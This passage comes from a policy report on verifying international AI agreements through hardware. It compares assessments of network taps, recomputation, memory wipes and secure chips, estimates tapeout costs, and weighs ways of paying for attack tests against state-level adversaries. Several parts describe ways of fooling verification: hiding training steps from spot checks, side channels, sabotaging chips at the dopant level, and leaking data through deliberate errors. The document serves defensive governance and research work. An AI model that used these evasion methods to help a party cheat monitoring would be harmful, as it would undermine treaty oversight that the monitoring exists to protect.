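| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals intelligence | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three hardware approaches until researchers make substantial progress. They think the three approaches that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Each approach, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and a state would use several in case one failed.

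They then list 14 open challenges. Eleven of them concern the hardware approaches:

- **Five are ways of checking.** Researchers need to confirm from the chips' traffic that a cluster ran only the job its owner claimed, and to estimate how hard an honest job would work the chips and how much power it would draw. They also need to detect code and data built to fool a partial re-run, to establish through a chip's system software which code, model and data it is using, and to compare a scan of a finished chip with the design the factory was meant to follow.
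- **Five are things to build:** open-source designs for chip security features, network taps, analog sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and small clusters that both sides can physically secure.
- **One is adoption.** Chipmakers would have to put the new security designs into leading AI chips.

The other three challenges, research funding, pilot programs and red-teaming, apply to every hardware approach. Baker and colleagues suggest running pilots through voluntary commitments by companies or collaborations with government AI safety institutes. They suggest that red-teaming could be done by companies, by intelligence agencies or through a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency.

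Baker and colleagues list only some of the problems and do not rank them, so the list cannot show which is furthest from a solution. Specialists may have tried and failed to solve a listed problem, or nobody may have had time to work on it. The problem with taps and sensors may be small, since Baker and colleagues say suitable products may already exist.

### Oxford's estimate of the time needed

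*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) assesses whether states could verify several kinds of AI agreement today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. Its verdicts are approximate, mostly yes, no or maybe, and its 27 authors do not necessarily agree with every claim.

Of the six example agreements assessed, only rules on computing in data centers would move from "no" to "yes" on verifiability after five years of work. Detecting and responding to an AI emergency would move from "no" to "maybe". The other four would barely change. For example, states can already verify that they are pooling resources for a shared project, while rules on AI-enabled weapons would stay hard to verify for political as well as technical reasons.

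Harack and colleagues say that data center verification appears possible "within a few years" if governments and researchers make a serious effort. In one scheme, engineers would build narrow-purpose verification devices and install them in data centers, and states would set up a separate data center, inspected by all of them, to run the confidential checks.

Harack and colleagues reached this conclusion under four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites, better algorithms quickly reduce the computing a given capability needs, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties cover even that work. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions, which strengthens the conclusion in one respect. But the assumptions have little bearing on how long a team needs to design a device, fix its faults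 and install it ten thousand times.

The estimate is a length of time, so it gives a date only once the serious effort begins. Milton's 15 full-time engineers are hard to describe as an effort on that scale. "A few years" fits Petrie and Aarne's estimate for devices added to existing servers, but it fits their longer estimate for new features inside AI chips less well.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is also optimistic, calling computing power one of the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers do. This supports work on hardware but does not help anyone choose between a tapeout and a field trial.

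### Amodo's grades

Of the three assessments, only Amodo's Verification SitRep grades pieces of engineering one by one. It covers a single design from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. The design combines network taps with recomputation and is meant to show that a data center is running finished models rather than training new ones.

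Two works report the grades. One is Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, an article about the company's own testbed. The other is *Fides*, an open-source program that simulates part of the design. Together they give individual grades for 12 of the 17 workstreams:

| Workstream | What it involves | Amodo's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation algorithms | Comparing a re-run with the record | Active |
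| Inference reproducibility workarounds | Allowing for small differences between honest runs | Active |
| Memory wipes | Proving that a machine has erased its stored data | Uncertain |
| Recomputation server security | Protecting the computer that does the re-running | Not on track |
| Verification reporting | Keeping a log of findings that nobody can quietly rewrite | Not on track |
| Tap installation | Making sure that taps are where they should be | Not on track |
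| Physical security and audits | Guarding and inspecting the site | Not on track |
| Side-channel wardens | Detecting hidden signals, such as a pattern in power use | Not on track |
| New tap types and bandwidth limits | Taps that record hashes of traffic, and caps on how much data can pass | Not started |
| Reproducible inference stack | Software that gives the same output every time | Not started |
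| Network reproducibility | Confirming that messages between machines arrived whole and unaltered | Not started |
| Recomputation red-teaming | Trying to get a false record past the re-run | Not started |

The remaining five are passive optical taps, traffic capture at the recomputation server, the path from storage to the machines running the model, side-channel shielding, and recomputation algorithms for frontier models. *Fides* gives totals of four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, but there are only 17 workstreams, so one of the totals is probably too high by one. Amodo put 12 or 13 of the 17 under "not started" or "not on track".

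Researchers have made the most progress on algorithms. They are working on methods for checking a re-run of a model when honest runs differ slightly, including TOPLOC and DiFR. TOPLOC uses a hash that changes little when the model's internal values change little. One version of DiFR reuses the random seed with which the model picked its words, so an honest re-run should pick almost all the same ones. Lucid Computing says there has been much less progress on almost everything needed to turn such methods into an installed system.

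A simulation in *Fides* shows why the installation work matters. A device hid one training step in each reporting period while declaring that it was only running a finished model. Spot checks had about a 46% chance of catching it in any one period, and more than a 99.7% chance over ten. But these figures assume that the record contains everything the device did. In a real data center, that depends on where the taps are and whether anyone has tampered with them, two areas that Amodo graded "not on track".

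Initial experiments support the "uncertain" grade for memory wipes. A verifier could require the prover to erase everything a machine stores, so that no data from an undeclared job survives. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates from these experiments that this would take about 24 hours on Nvidia's GB200 system, because its disks are slow to overwrite. Wiping a compute tray without disks would take about 43 minutes. Daily wipes would therefore take up the whole day with the disks and 3% of it without them, so the method's usefulness depends on whether designers can keep disks out of the machines.

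Amodo's labels mix whether anyone is working on a problem with whether the work is going fast enough. An "active" workstream may still be years from finished, and one that is "not on track" may be well ahead of one that nobody has started. Whether work is "on track" also depends on the assumed schedule. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act, which leaves little time. Someone who expected slower progress might judge the same work to be on time.

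### The assessments side by side

In this table, "behind" means the assessors call a step unsolved, not yet built, not started or not on track. The Oxford column covers the report's main findings.

| Step | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Amodo's SitRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of checking the record | Behind: five open challenges | Not mentioned | Mixed: two workstreams active, two not started |
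| Taps, sensors and enclosures | Behind, though existing taps and sensors might do | Behind: data centers need purpose-built devices | Behind: new tap types not started |
| A secure place to run the checks | Behind: trusted clusters | Behind: a jointly inspected data center | Behind: server security not on track |
| **Custom chips** | Partly: new security designs that chipmakers would adopt | Partly: purpose-built hardware, which need not include a new chip | Not mentioned |
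| **State-level attack tests** | Behind: red-teaming, possibly by intelligence agencies | Not mentioned | Partly: red-teaming of recomputation not started |
| **Field trials** | Behind: pilot programs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Installation | Partly: a drawback of sensors | Behind | Behind: tap installation and physical audits not on track |

None of the assessors names a tapeout as a step that is behind. Baker and colleagues come closest, but they want chipmakers to adopt better designs in their own products, and a philanthropist could not bring that about by funding one production run.

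Baker and colleagues and Amodo both say attack testing is behind, but they mean different tests. Baker and colleagues want a system that works against states, and they suggest intelligence agencies among the testers. Amodo's workstream is about fooling the re-run, which a skilled programmer could attempt without a laboratory. That work would not show whether a laser could extract a key from the recomputation server. The 2026 call for papers for the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* also supports the broader concern. It includes the question of how to evaluate verification mechanisms against attackers who evade, spoof or hide work. If specialists still have to ask that, a funder of an attack test would also have to pay someone to decide what counts as passing.

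Only Baker and colleagues name field trials, and "pilot programs" is a loose match because a company could run a pilot on a few spare servers, which would make it a testbed rather than a field trial.

All three assessments list two steps as behind: building the monitoring devices, such as taps, and setting up a secure place to run the checks. Neither is among the three steps that people in the field usually describe as unfunded. The secure place must assure the prover that its model weights and data cannot leak, and assure the verifier that the prover has not altered the results. Longview's five areas did not include such a facility, although the enclosures it asked for would help protect one.

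### How independent the assessors are

The agreement among the three assessments is weaker evidence because their authors overlap. Miles Brundage is an author of both the RAND paper and the Oxford report. The Oxford authors also include Aarne, who worked on several of the designs and reports that RAND and others draw on, and Aaron Scher of MIRI. Later researchers have also adopted RAND's categories. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an Oxford design for network taps, defines its scope with the subgoals that Baker and colleagues numbered. When a paper that uses RAND's categories repeats an item from RAND's list, it adds little evidence that the item belongs there.

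Amodo has a direct interest in the grades it gives. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on memory wipes, power analysis, tap design and packet hashing. Lucid uses the SitRep to justify its testbed, and Amodo's article promotes that testbed. A funder who read both companies' accounts could easily take them as independent judgments, even though the companies have complementary products.

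This interest could bias the grades in either direction. A company might overstate its progress to attract customers, or overstate the remaining problems to attract grants. Amodo did give a lukewarm grade to memory wipes, which it works on, and it published the slow result. But at least one grade is hard to reconcile with its other statements. The SitRep lists new tap types as "not started", while Amodo's article includes tap design and packet hashing in its current work. The work may have begun after the grading, or the grade may refer to something more specific.

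Amodo also probably knows more than any outsider about how far the work has come. In a field this small, an assessor with no stake in the subject would probably miss problems that show up only on a test bench. A useful check would be for two people from competing teams to grade the same 17 workstreams separately and publish where they disagree.

### Late steps and unnecessary ones

Steps that come late in development look behind in any young field because they depend on earlier ones. Baker and colleagues want people to red-team "developed proposals", which can't happen until someone has developed one, and field trials need a device that works. A grade of "not started" on a late step is therefore weak evidence that funders have neglected it.

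Some of the red-teaming does not have to wait for a finished device. TOPLOC and DiFR already exist as software, so attacks on them could start now, given programmers and computing time. *Fides* reports simple attacks on a rewritten version of TOPLOC, but cautions that this is not the same as attacking the production system.

Some steps may be missing because some designs don't need them. The SitRep has no workstream for a tapeout, and neither the taps nor the re-running in Amodo's design obviously requires one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, also doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. It separates the fast computers that re-run the work from the small security-critical parts, which each side secures for itself. Skipping a tapeout saves money under that design, but a custom chip may be essential for a FlexHEG on the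 network path. Whether custom chips are behind therefore depends on which design a funder has in mind, and the donors of the 2024 round were paying for FlexHEGs.

Attack tests and field trials are harder to leave out. A system built from taps and re-running still has a server that a hostile state would try to break into, and its taps still have to keep working despite repairs, cable changes and staff who want to get on with their work. Amodo's 17 workstreams probably omit a field trial because each covers one component or procedure, and a trial would test them all together.

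## What custom chips would cost and whether they are needed

Only some designs need a custom chip, so whether a tapeout is worth paying for depends on its price and on which design governments would trust.

### From design to working chip

Engineers describe a chip's logic in a specialized programming language, and software turns the description into a layout of gates and wires. For memory, clock circuits and connections to the outside world, they usually license ready-made blocks from other companies. Idaho Scientific, for example, is developing a secure processor around a core licensed from the design company Synopsys, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025). Licensing saves time, but the owner of a block usually keeps its contents secret, which is a problem if a rival government is supposed to inspect the chip.

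The team then simulates the design to look for errors, because nobody can patch a wiring mistake after manufacture. Chip engineers call this step verification, which is unrelated to verifying treaties. For chips made on the most advanced processes, TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* cites estimates by the consultancy IBS of $154 million for verification and $314 million for software. A small security chip would cost a tiny fraction of that, but it needs unusually thorough checking because one flaw can defeat its purpose.

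At tapeout, the team sends the finished layout to a factory. The factory makes masks, which are plates carrying the pattern for each layer of the chip, and uses them to print the layers onto silicon wafers. It cuts the wafers into bare chips, which then go into packages with electrical contacts. Engineers test the packaged chips and often find a fault that requires new masks and a second run. The industry directory AnySilicon lists expensive second attempts among the features of one common older process, and advises against using shared runs with that process for designs that are still changing.

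The whole sequence usually takes two years or longer and ends with a tapeout budgeted at nearly $1 million, according to MIPS's *Accelerating Chip Prototype to Product* (2026). MIPS, a processor designer owned by the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, is advertising a faster route, so it has a reason to make the usual one sound slow.

### What an FPGA cannot show

An FPGA can run the same logic as the finished chip, so a team can use one to test much of what a security chip does, including whether it refuses unsigned software, whether the rules for approving updates work, and whether two processors running in lockstep detect each other's errors. A prototype can also be cheap. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. They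 did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

Some properties belong to the physical chip, and an FPGA gives little information about them:

- **Speed.** The switches that make an FPGA reprogrammable also slow it down. A design that is too slow on an FPGA may be fast enough as a chip, and engineers learn the real speed only from the chip's own layout.
- **Power.** An FPGA uses more electricity for the same work. Attackers can also work out keys from tiny variations in power use, which depend on how the circuits are laid out. A leak on the FPGA may be absent from the chip, and the chip may leak where the FPGA did not.
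- **Tamper resistance.** Sensors for voltage glitches, lasers and heat are analog circuits that designers place among the logic. An FPGA has only the sensors its manufacturer included.
- **Key storage.** A chip can keep a key in antifuses, which are tiny connections that can be set once and never reset, or derive it from random physical differences between one chip and the next. Both depend on how the factory made that chip.

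Petrie and colleagues also suggest scattering thousands or millions of antifuses, which are bits that can be set only once, through the GPU so that a tamper alarm could permanently disable it by setting them. A team without the GPU designer's help could simulate this on an FPGA but could not add it to a real GPU.

These limits matter less if the finished device will contain an FPGA. The test results then apply to the product itself, and no tapeout is necessary.

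### Prices by process

Manufacturers name their processes in nanometers, and a smaller number generally means a newer, more expensive process that fits more circuitry into the same area. Small customers can share the cost of a set of masks by joining a run in which the factory prints several customers' designs on one wafer. Europractice, a European service that books these shared runs for universities and companies, publishes prices and dates.

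| Route | Process | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run | 130 nm, IHP | €1,000 to €1,500 per mm² |
| Shared run | 28 nm, GlobalFoundries | €12,430 per mm², at least €49,720 |
| Shared run | 12 nm, GlobalFoundries | €27,500 per mm², at least €110,000 |
| Full mask set | 65 nm, TSMC | about $500,000 |
| Full mask set | 28 nm, TSMC | about $1.2 million |
| Full mask set | 7 nm | more than $10 million |
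| Full mask set | 3 nm | up to about $40 million |

The GlobalFoundries prices are Europractice's standard 2026 rates, and customers who meet certain conditions pay about 9% less. The low price from IHP, a German research institute with its own factory, applies to runs on which customers publish their designs, a condition that would suit an open-source security chip. The 65 nm and 28 nm mask prices come from the Paul Scherrer Institute's undated slides, *TSMC 28nm overview*, which attribute the 28 nm figure to a specialist. Both prices fit the general ranges in SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, the source for the 7 nm and 3 nm figures.

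IHP takes about six months to return chips from its cheapest run, and supplies 20 of them without packages. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is faster on newer processes. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists a 16 nm run that starts on February 2 and ships around May 1, and a 7 nm run that starts on April 7 and ships around August 6. But customers had to reserve a place on the February run by October 24, 2025, so they wait at least six months. The schedule has six 16 nm runs in 2026 but only two at 7 nm, so a team that misses a 7 nm date may lose several months. A full run goes through the same factory steps, so it is unlikely to be much quicker.

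Masks are a small part of the cost of a large commercial chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* discusses an estimate of $542 million for a 5 nm chip. Such estimates have tended to fall as a process matures, and the one for 28 nm dropped from about $85 million to $51 million. A similar discount would bring a 5 nm chip down to about $280 million, which is still about 68 times the whole 2024 FlexHEG round. No philanthropist in this field could pay for a new AI chip. Their realistic options are to fund a small chip on an older process or a block that a chipmaker adds to its own product.

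### A budget for a small security chip

Suppose a team wants a 10 mm² chip made on GlobalFoundries' 28 nm process. One shared manufacturing run costs about $143,000 at $1.15 to the euro, and the team plans for two. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years, or $2 million to $8 million at $200,000 per person-year. The table's figures for licenses, software, packaging and testing are rough assumptions.

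| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | $2.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Licensed blocks and design software | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Two shared runs | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Packaging, test boards and laboratory work | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| **Total for working samples** | **$3.0 million** | **$10.3 million** |
| One full mask set, for production | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
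| **Total ready for production** | **$4.2 million** | **$11.5 million** |

The budget leaves out independent attack tests on the finished chip. It may also be too low for the processor Petrie and Aarne would like, which would match the computing power of one of the 192 main processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. Building it on an old manufacturing process would take a larger, hotter chip. Petrie and Aarne say a slower processor might be enough.

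The samples would cost between 2.4 and 8.4 times the largest grant in the 2024 round, which was $1.2 million. The low estimate is nearly three-quarters of that round's total, and the high one is slightly above the top of Longview's advertised range. The two shared runs account for only 10% of the low estimate and 3% of the high one, and seven of the nine grants in the 2024 round were larger than the price of a single run. Most of the remaining cost is salaries, so a funder who wants to close this gap would mainly be paying a chip design team for several years.

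Defense projects suggest the range is about right. The U.S. Department of Defense lists Idaho Scientific's processor at $7.8 million over three years, with the first year spent on design and an FPGA demonstration. It lists $2.8 million for a University of Notre Dame project to develop an encryption engine, which is only one component of a security chip.

### The OpenTitan precedent

Petrie and Aarne suggest designers could start from OpenTitan, an open-source design for a chip that checks a computer's software as it starts up and protects its keys. Google announced the project in November 2019 with lowRISC, a nonprofit engineering company in Cambridge, England. Their partners included the chipmaker Nuvoton, the disk maker Western Digital and the university ETH Zurich. The companies supported OpenTitan largely by assigning their own engineers to it, and do not seem to have published a total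 cost.

The partners announced working commercial chips in February 2024, just over four years after the launch, and production began in 2025. They also delivered designs, tests and documentation that anyone can inspect and reuse. Although this is the best-known open-source security chip, some of its physical parts, including the flash memory, are still proprietary.

A verification chip based on OpenTitan should take less time than OpenTitan did, because the team would start from a tested design. The team would still have to add features that verification needs, such as encryption that can keep up with a network card. If it started in early 2027 and took as long as OpenTitan's team, it would have chips in the spring of 2031, after most of the data center construction that Petrie and Aarne hoped to reach in time. If it took three years, as Idaho Scientific did, it would finish in 2030.

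OpenTitan's backers also wanted the chip for their own products. Google needed a trustworthy security chip for the machines it sells and runs, and Nuvoton sells the chips. Nobody yet buys verification chips, so a similar project would need a funder who doesn't expect a product in return.

### No announced tapeout

No AI verification project seems to have announced a funded or scheduled tapeout. This is weak evidence that none exists, since it rests on one web search and a company could be designing a chip without saying so. Some of the general support from the 2024 round, or some of Longview's unpublished grants, may also have gone to chip design.

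Two funded projects come close in different ways. The first is GUARD, a $4.8 million US defense project in which Northrop Grumman is combining a security processor with commercial Nvidia GPUs for military use. The project aims to develop this combination from an early concept into parts that engineers have validated in a realistic setting. The design is technically close to a FlexHEG, but it protects a GPU on behalf of its owner, not against the owner.

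The other project is linked to ARIA, which commissioned the FlexHEG study. AI Spectrum India's *Signaloid Unveils New AI Accelerator ASIC Focused on Low-Energy Physical AI Computing* reports that the British company Signaloid has taped out a chip for low-energy AI computing, and that ARIA will receive systems based on it. The chip has no verification function, but ARIA's interest in it suggests that the agency does not object to custom chips as such.

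### Whether both sides must trust the same chip

FlexHEG's designers want a separate secure processor beside each AI chip. Petrie and colleagues argue that outsiders could audit a small open-source processor more easily than a security feature built into a proprietary GPU, and that the same processor could serve several makes of AI chip. But someone could intercept AI chips before a separate processor is attached and use them without restrictions. Designers could prevent this by making each AI chip work only when paired with its own processor, or by moving the processor into the AI chip.

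Building the processor into the AI chip would take longer and need the chipmaker's help, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be the most secure option. Signals that stay inside a chip are hard to alter, and a factory that printed the processor and the AI chip from the same masks could not easily leave the processor out of some copies.

Naci Cankaya of MIRI argues against any such shared processor in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the LessWrong draft that makes the same recommendation, appears to be a version of this paper, so the two should count as one opinion. Cankaya's main reason is that nobody can reliably prove that a chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of the impurities that make its transistors work. This adds no circuits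 and doesn't alter the layout, so an inspector would probably miss it even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

In his design, where each side's devices check the other's, a verifier's tap in the prover's data center would work like this:

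1. The tap reads the traffic and sends hashes of it along an optical fiber. A glass splitter divides the light so that the prover receives the same signal as the verifier.
2. The prover calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. Any difference means that the tap may be sending out something else.
3. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or color of the light, so the prover's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back into fresh light before it leaves.
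4. The verifier does not trust that equipment, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the tap, which checks that the prover has not altered it.

The parts both sides rely on are glass fibers and one-way optical links, which inspectors can examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory.

Re-running the work follows the same principle. At least three computers, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party, receive the same records inside a sealed room, and no verdict leaves until they agree. Each party can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation, even chips it does not trust. A small trusted device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so a rigged chip cannot copy it.

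This removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, but each side still has to trust its own chip. Cankaya counts any chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made and assembled it in its own country. The United States and China could both do that with simple chips. A country without chip factories would have to rely on an ally, and the ally could plant a flaw.

Both designs would compare the results of processors from different manufacturers, but Petrie and Aarne would do this inside one device instead of across a room. The central disagreement is whether random scans of finished chips could rule out planted flaws with reasonable confidence. If they could, a shared processor would be worth building. If Cankaya is right that they can't, a tapeout would produce a chip that one of the two governments had good reason to reject, however well it worked.

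### The agreements each design could serve

FlexHEG can block a computation before it happens, whereas taps and re-running can only reveal it afterwards. This difference determines which agreements each could support.

| Agreement | FlexHEG | Taps and a sealed audit room |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the size of training runs | Could stop a run at the limit | Could find the run later from a sample of records |
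| Release only of approved models | Could require a passed test before a large training run continues | Could re-run samples and compare the model with an approved list |
| A ban on certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns | Difficult, because judging outputs may take a large AI model | Could screen sampled outputs with software that inspectors update |
| Conditions on chips exported to a country without resident inspectors | Could stop the chips when a license expires | Poorly suited, because the site needs guards and inspections |
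| Continued limits after a state leaves the agreement | Possible only with a tamper-responsive enclosure that holds | None, though the other side would notice the withdrawal |

Cankaya expects a serious agreement to cover the rules in the second and third rows, and thinks that checking only totals would miss covert development. He calls covert use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect, because the model itself is legal. Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example is a total, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each approach has an advantage, since a cap on training is easier to define and a ban on uses targets the harm more directly. Governments have not yet said which kind of rule they would accept.

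Both designs have serious unsolved problems. Even on the network card, a FlexHEG reads the AI chip's memory from outside, so a skilled owner might be able to falsify the readings. Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious version also requires a reliable way to record every calculation that thousands of chips perform together. They call this a major research project and estimate that its main components would take about 24 person-years. This work is separate from the chip, so this version would still be unfinished after a successful tapeout.

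Cankaya's design requires nearly all the traffic leaving a group of servers to be explainable from the traffic entering it, and he does not know how far that is practical. Training is harder to monitor than ordinary use because the chips exchange far more data. Nobody has demonstrated the permanently wired FPGA that his design would use to strip hidden signals from network traffic. A malicious device could also leak one bit at a time by producing deliberate errors, so the two sides would have to agree on how many errors to tolerate. Cankaya explicitly asks for corrections, and some of these problems may be worse than he thinks.

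Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally under 1%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in normal conditions, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level political support. Nobody has shown that either design can meet its target.

### Why chipmakers might be the better payers

Chipmakers already sell most of the parts that a verification system needs. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, one of which can access everything on the chip, including its memory. Nvidia could in principle use some of them for verification by issuing a signed firmware update, without making a new chip. Amazon installs its own network cards in Nvidia's rack-scale systems, so a large buyer can replace the part where Petrie and Aarne would most like to put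 a verification processor.

A company already designing its next GPU could add a security block at a modest extra cost. It would pay for engineers' time and a little chip area, but it would need to buy the mask set, which might cost $10 million to $40 million, with or without the block. An outside funder could not pay separately for the same block in a leading GPU, because the block would have to be part of the chipmaker's own design. A customer's order or a legal requirement might persuade the chipmaker to include it, but a grant could not persuade a company that earns $96 billion in a quarter, as Nvidia recently did.

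In an essay proposing a public research program, IFP argues that chip companies will probably not do this by themselves, and certainly not in time for the next few years of data center construction. It says that none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives, and compares verification to other public goods that companies undersupply. The essay's author also wrote the FlexHEG reports, so this is an advocate's view, but it is plausible because few customers are asking for a device that would report on them.

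Governments might also distrust a chip from the manufacturer. If the Chinese government were asked to accept verification by a closed processor from an American company, it would have to trust both the company and the US government. An open design that both governments had examined would help, but chipmakers have little reason to pay for one. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an open-source block that any manufacturer could add to its own chips. They want the block manufactured and tested, but a few dozen samples from a shared production run would be enough.

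Outside money is better suited to this earlier work. Petrie and Aarne's proposed study of whether existing network cards would be enough would take 2 to 4 person-years and cost about $400,000 to $800,000, less than some of the grants in the 2024 round. If existing cards were enough, nobody would need to design a new processor for the network path. Otherwise, the next expense would be the open design and its samples, at roughly $3 million to $10 million. IFP proposes about $30 million over three years for a mature prototype of the whole system, which companies would then develop into a product. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside effort to develop a working FlexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million.

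Paying for a production run makes sense only once someone has agreed to install the chips. The management module is the simplest case because it is easy to swap, which is one reason to share Longview's preference for retrofits. A network card needs the cooperation of an operator or a GPU designer, and a block inside the GPU needs the chipmaker's cooperation from the start. A donor who bought a $1.2 million mask set before securing an agreement could end up with thousands of working chips that no one will install.

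## Testing prototypes against state-level attackers

Before governments rely on any verification design, someone has to try to defeat it. University groups, security companies and contests can do part of that work, but a national intelligence service has advantages they cannot reproduce.

### What a state adds

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report led by Sella Nevo, grades attackers on five levels. The middle level is roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. The top level is roughly 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. The levels describe attackers trying to steal a company's model, but a treaty violator would attack similar machines in similar buildings.

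Typical testers differ from an intelligence service in five ways:

| | University group | Security company | Open contest | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A professor and a few students | A few specialists | Whoever enters | Hundreds, many of whom never publish |
| Equipment | A shared laboratory | Its own laboratory | What entrants own | Its own laboratories and those of the national chip industry |
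| Supply chain | Buys the finished product | Gets what the client sends | Gets what the organizer hands out | May be able to alter parts before delivery |
| Time | A few years, part-time | Weeks or months | Days to months | Years, with copies to practice on |
| Pressure on employees | None | Mild deception, if the client agrees | None | Bribery, blackmail, legal orders and planted staff |

More funding can narrow the gap between testers and state-level attackers in staff, equipment and time, but not in methods, because testers can't lawfully blackmail a technician or intercept a stranger's shipment. IFP notes that an ordinary attack test would probably not reveal that an attacker could defeat a system by blackmailing an employee or planting a flaw in the hardware. It suggests that experts also review the design on paper to identify who could be pressured and where a part could be swapped.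 This review costs little and can start before a prototype exists.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to protect American AI systems against the most capable states. The program would cover hardware, software, personnel and facilities. A laboratory attack on a single module tests at most the hardware and software. The owner of a monitored data center hires its guards and technicians, so a cheating state would already control the personnel and the building.

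### What a certificate covers

Governments already certify secure hardware. The current US standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. An accredited laboratory checks a device against a published list of requirements, and at level 4 the device must detect a break-in from any direction and erase its secrets. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, a laboratory checks the vendor's claims about what its product protects against. At the higher levels, evaluators also attack the product and score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it took. Laboratories quote a price for each product and rarely publish it, so funders have no standard figure to budget from for either scheme.

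A certificate shows that a device, in the configuration the laboratory examined, met a fixed list of requirements or the vendor's own claims on the day of the test. Longview Philanthropy calls FIPS 140-3 a good starting point but expects securing AI chips to take new research. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding requirements to the two highest FIPS levels to cover high-performance hardware and the leakage of secrets through physical signals. They also want regular audits against such a standard.

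Certified parts may need retesting for this new use, because the likely attacker is the user. O'Gara and colleagues add that a component few people had reason to attack could become a valuable target once a treaty depended on it. Ansari similarly warns that sealed processing areas in AI chips that are secure in an ordinary data center may not be secure in other settings. Researchers have defeated security features in commercial processors at modest cost.

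Common Criteria's scoring of attacks could be more useful to this field than its certificates. A treaty negotiator can use a result such as "three specialists needed five months, and then two days for each further unit", and a funder could ask for results in this form without waiting for a new standard.

### Three ways to pay for an attack

In its 2025 call, Longview offered to pay for attack tests that would either find a device's weaknesses or convince observers, including those with no technical background, that it resists sophisticated attacks.

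A dedicated team can spend months on one device, build equipment to attack it, and test it again after the builders have made repairs. This is the best way to learn how much an attack costs and how much cheaper the next one would be. Five specialists at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, about a quarter of the 2024 FlexHEG round, not including the hardware they would try to break. Even if they failed, another team might succeed.

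**A closed contest** gives several vetted teams time and money to attack the same device. If four teams of three worked for six months, salaries would come to $1.2 million, and each team would need its own copies of the device. The funder could then compare the results. A flaw that all four teams found is probably easy to find, while four different flaws would suggest there are probably more that no team found. The organizer can also keep flaws confidential until the builders have fixed them.

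**An open contest**, which anyone can enter, suits a search for flaws that attackers could exploit at low cost. There may be many of these. According to the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, there are numerous low-cost ways to undermine monitoring that doesn't rest on secure hardware. But a contest that nobody wins is weak evidence that a prototype is secure, since the best attackers may not have entered. Someone who did find a serious flaw might also keep it secret or sell it, and an intelligence service could pay far more than a charity.

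Existing hardware contests are short and tightly defined. MITRE's *Attack Phase Flags and Scenarios*, the rules for a 2026 contest, describes a fictional company that hires entrants to attack several candidate designs for a file storage system. The scenario has three devices with set permissions and a fixed list of goals. This teaches people to attack hardware, but a state would choose its own goals. In a 2026 contest hosted by Texas A&M, entrants built AI agents to look for security weaknesses. It ran for nine weeks, and finalists had six days to submit their code after receiving the test environment.

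Software tests may become much cheaper if AI agents can do part of the search for vulnerabilities, but attackers will have the same tools. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months, which would make them about five times greater a year after a test. A device that passed would need retesting, so a funder should budget for a series of tests.

Prize money works best when success is easy to measure. IFP cites ZPrize, an industry contest that paid out more than $4 million for faster ways to prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its data. Average speeds improved by 2.3 to 11.3 times. Anyone could check those gains by timing the calculations, but no comparable measurement can show that a prototype is unbreakable.

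Longview thought the ideal applicant might be an experienced team that ran its own attacks and organized several contests over time. It wanted to start with features that many mechanisms share, such as the memory that stores a chip's secret keys and the check a chip runs on its software at startup, because a flaw there would weaken several devices at once. Longview was especially interested in flaws that chipmakers could fix only in the next generation of chips.

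It also required testers to work closely with the people building each new device. This saves the testers weeks of working out how the device functions, and a state might well obtain the drawings anyway. But builders can steer testers toward the parts they are proud of. A funder could avoid this by giving the testers every document and letting them write the test plan alone.

### What has been tested so far

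Few attack tests on verification prototypes are public:

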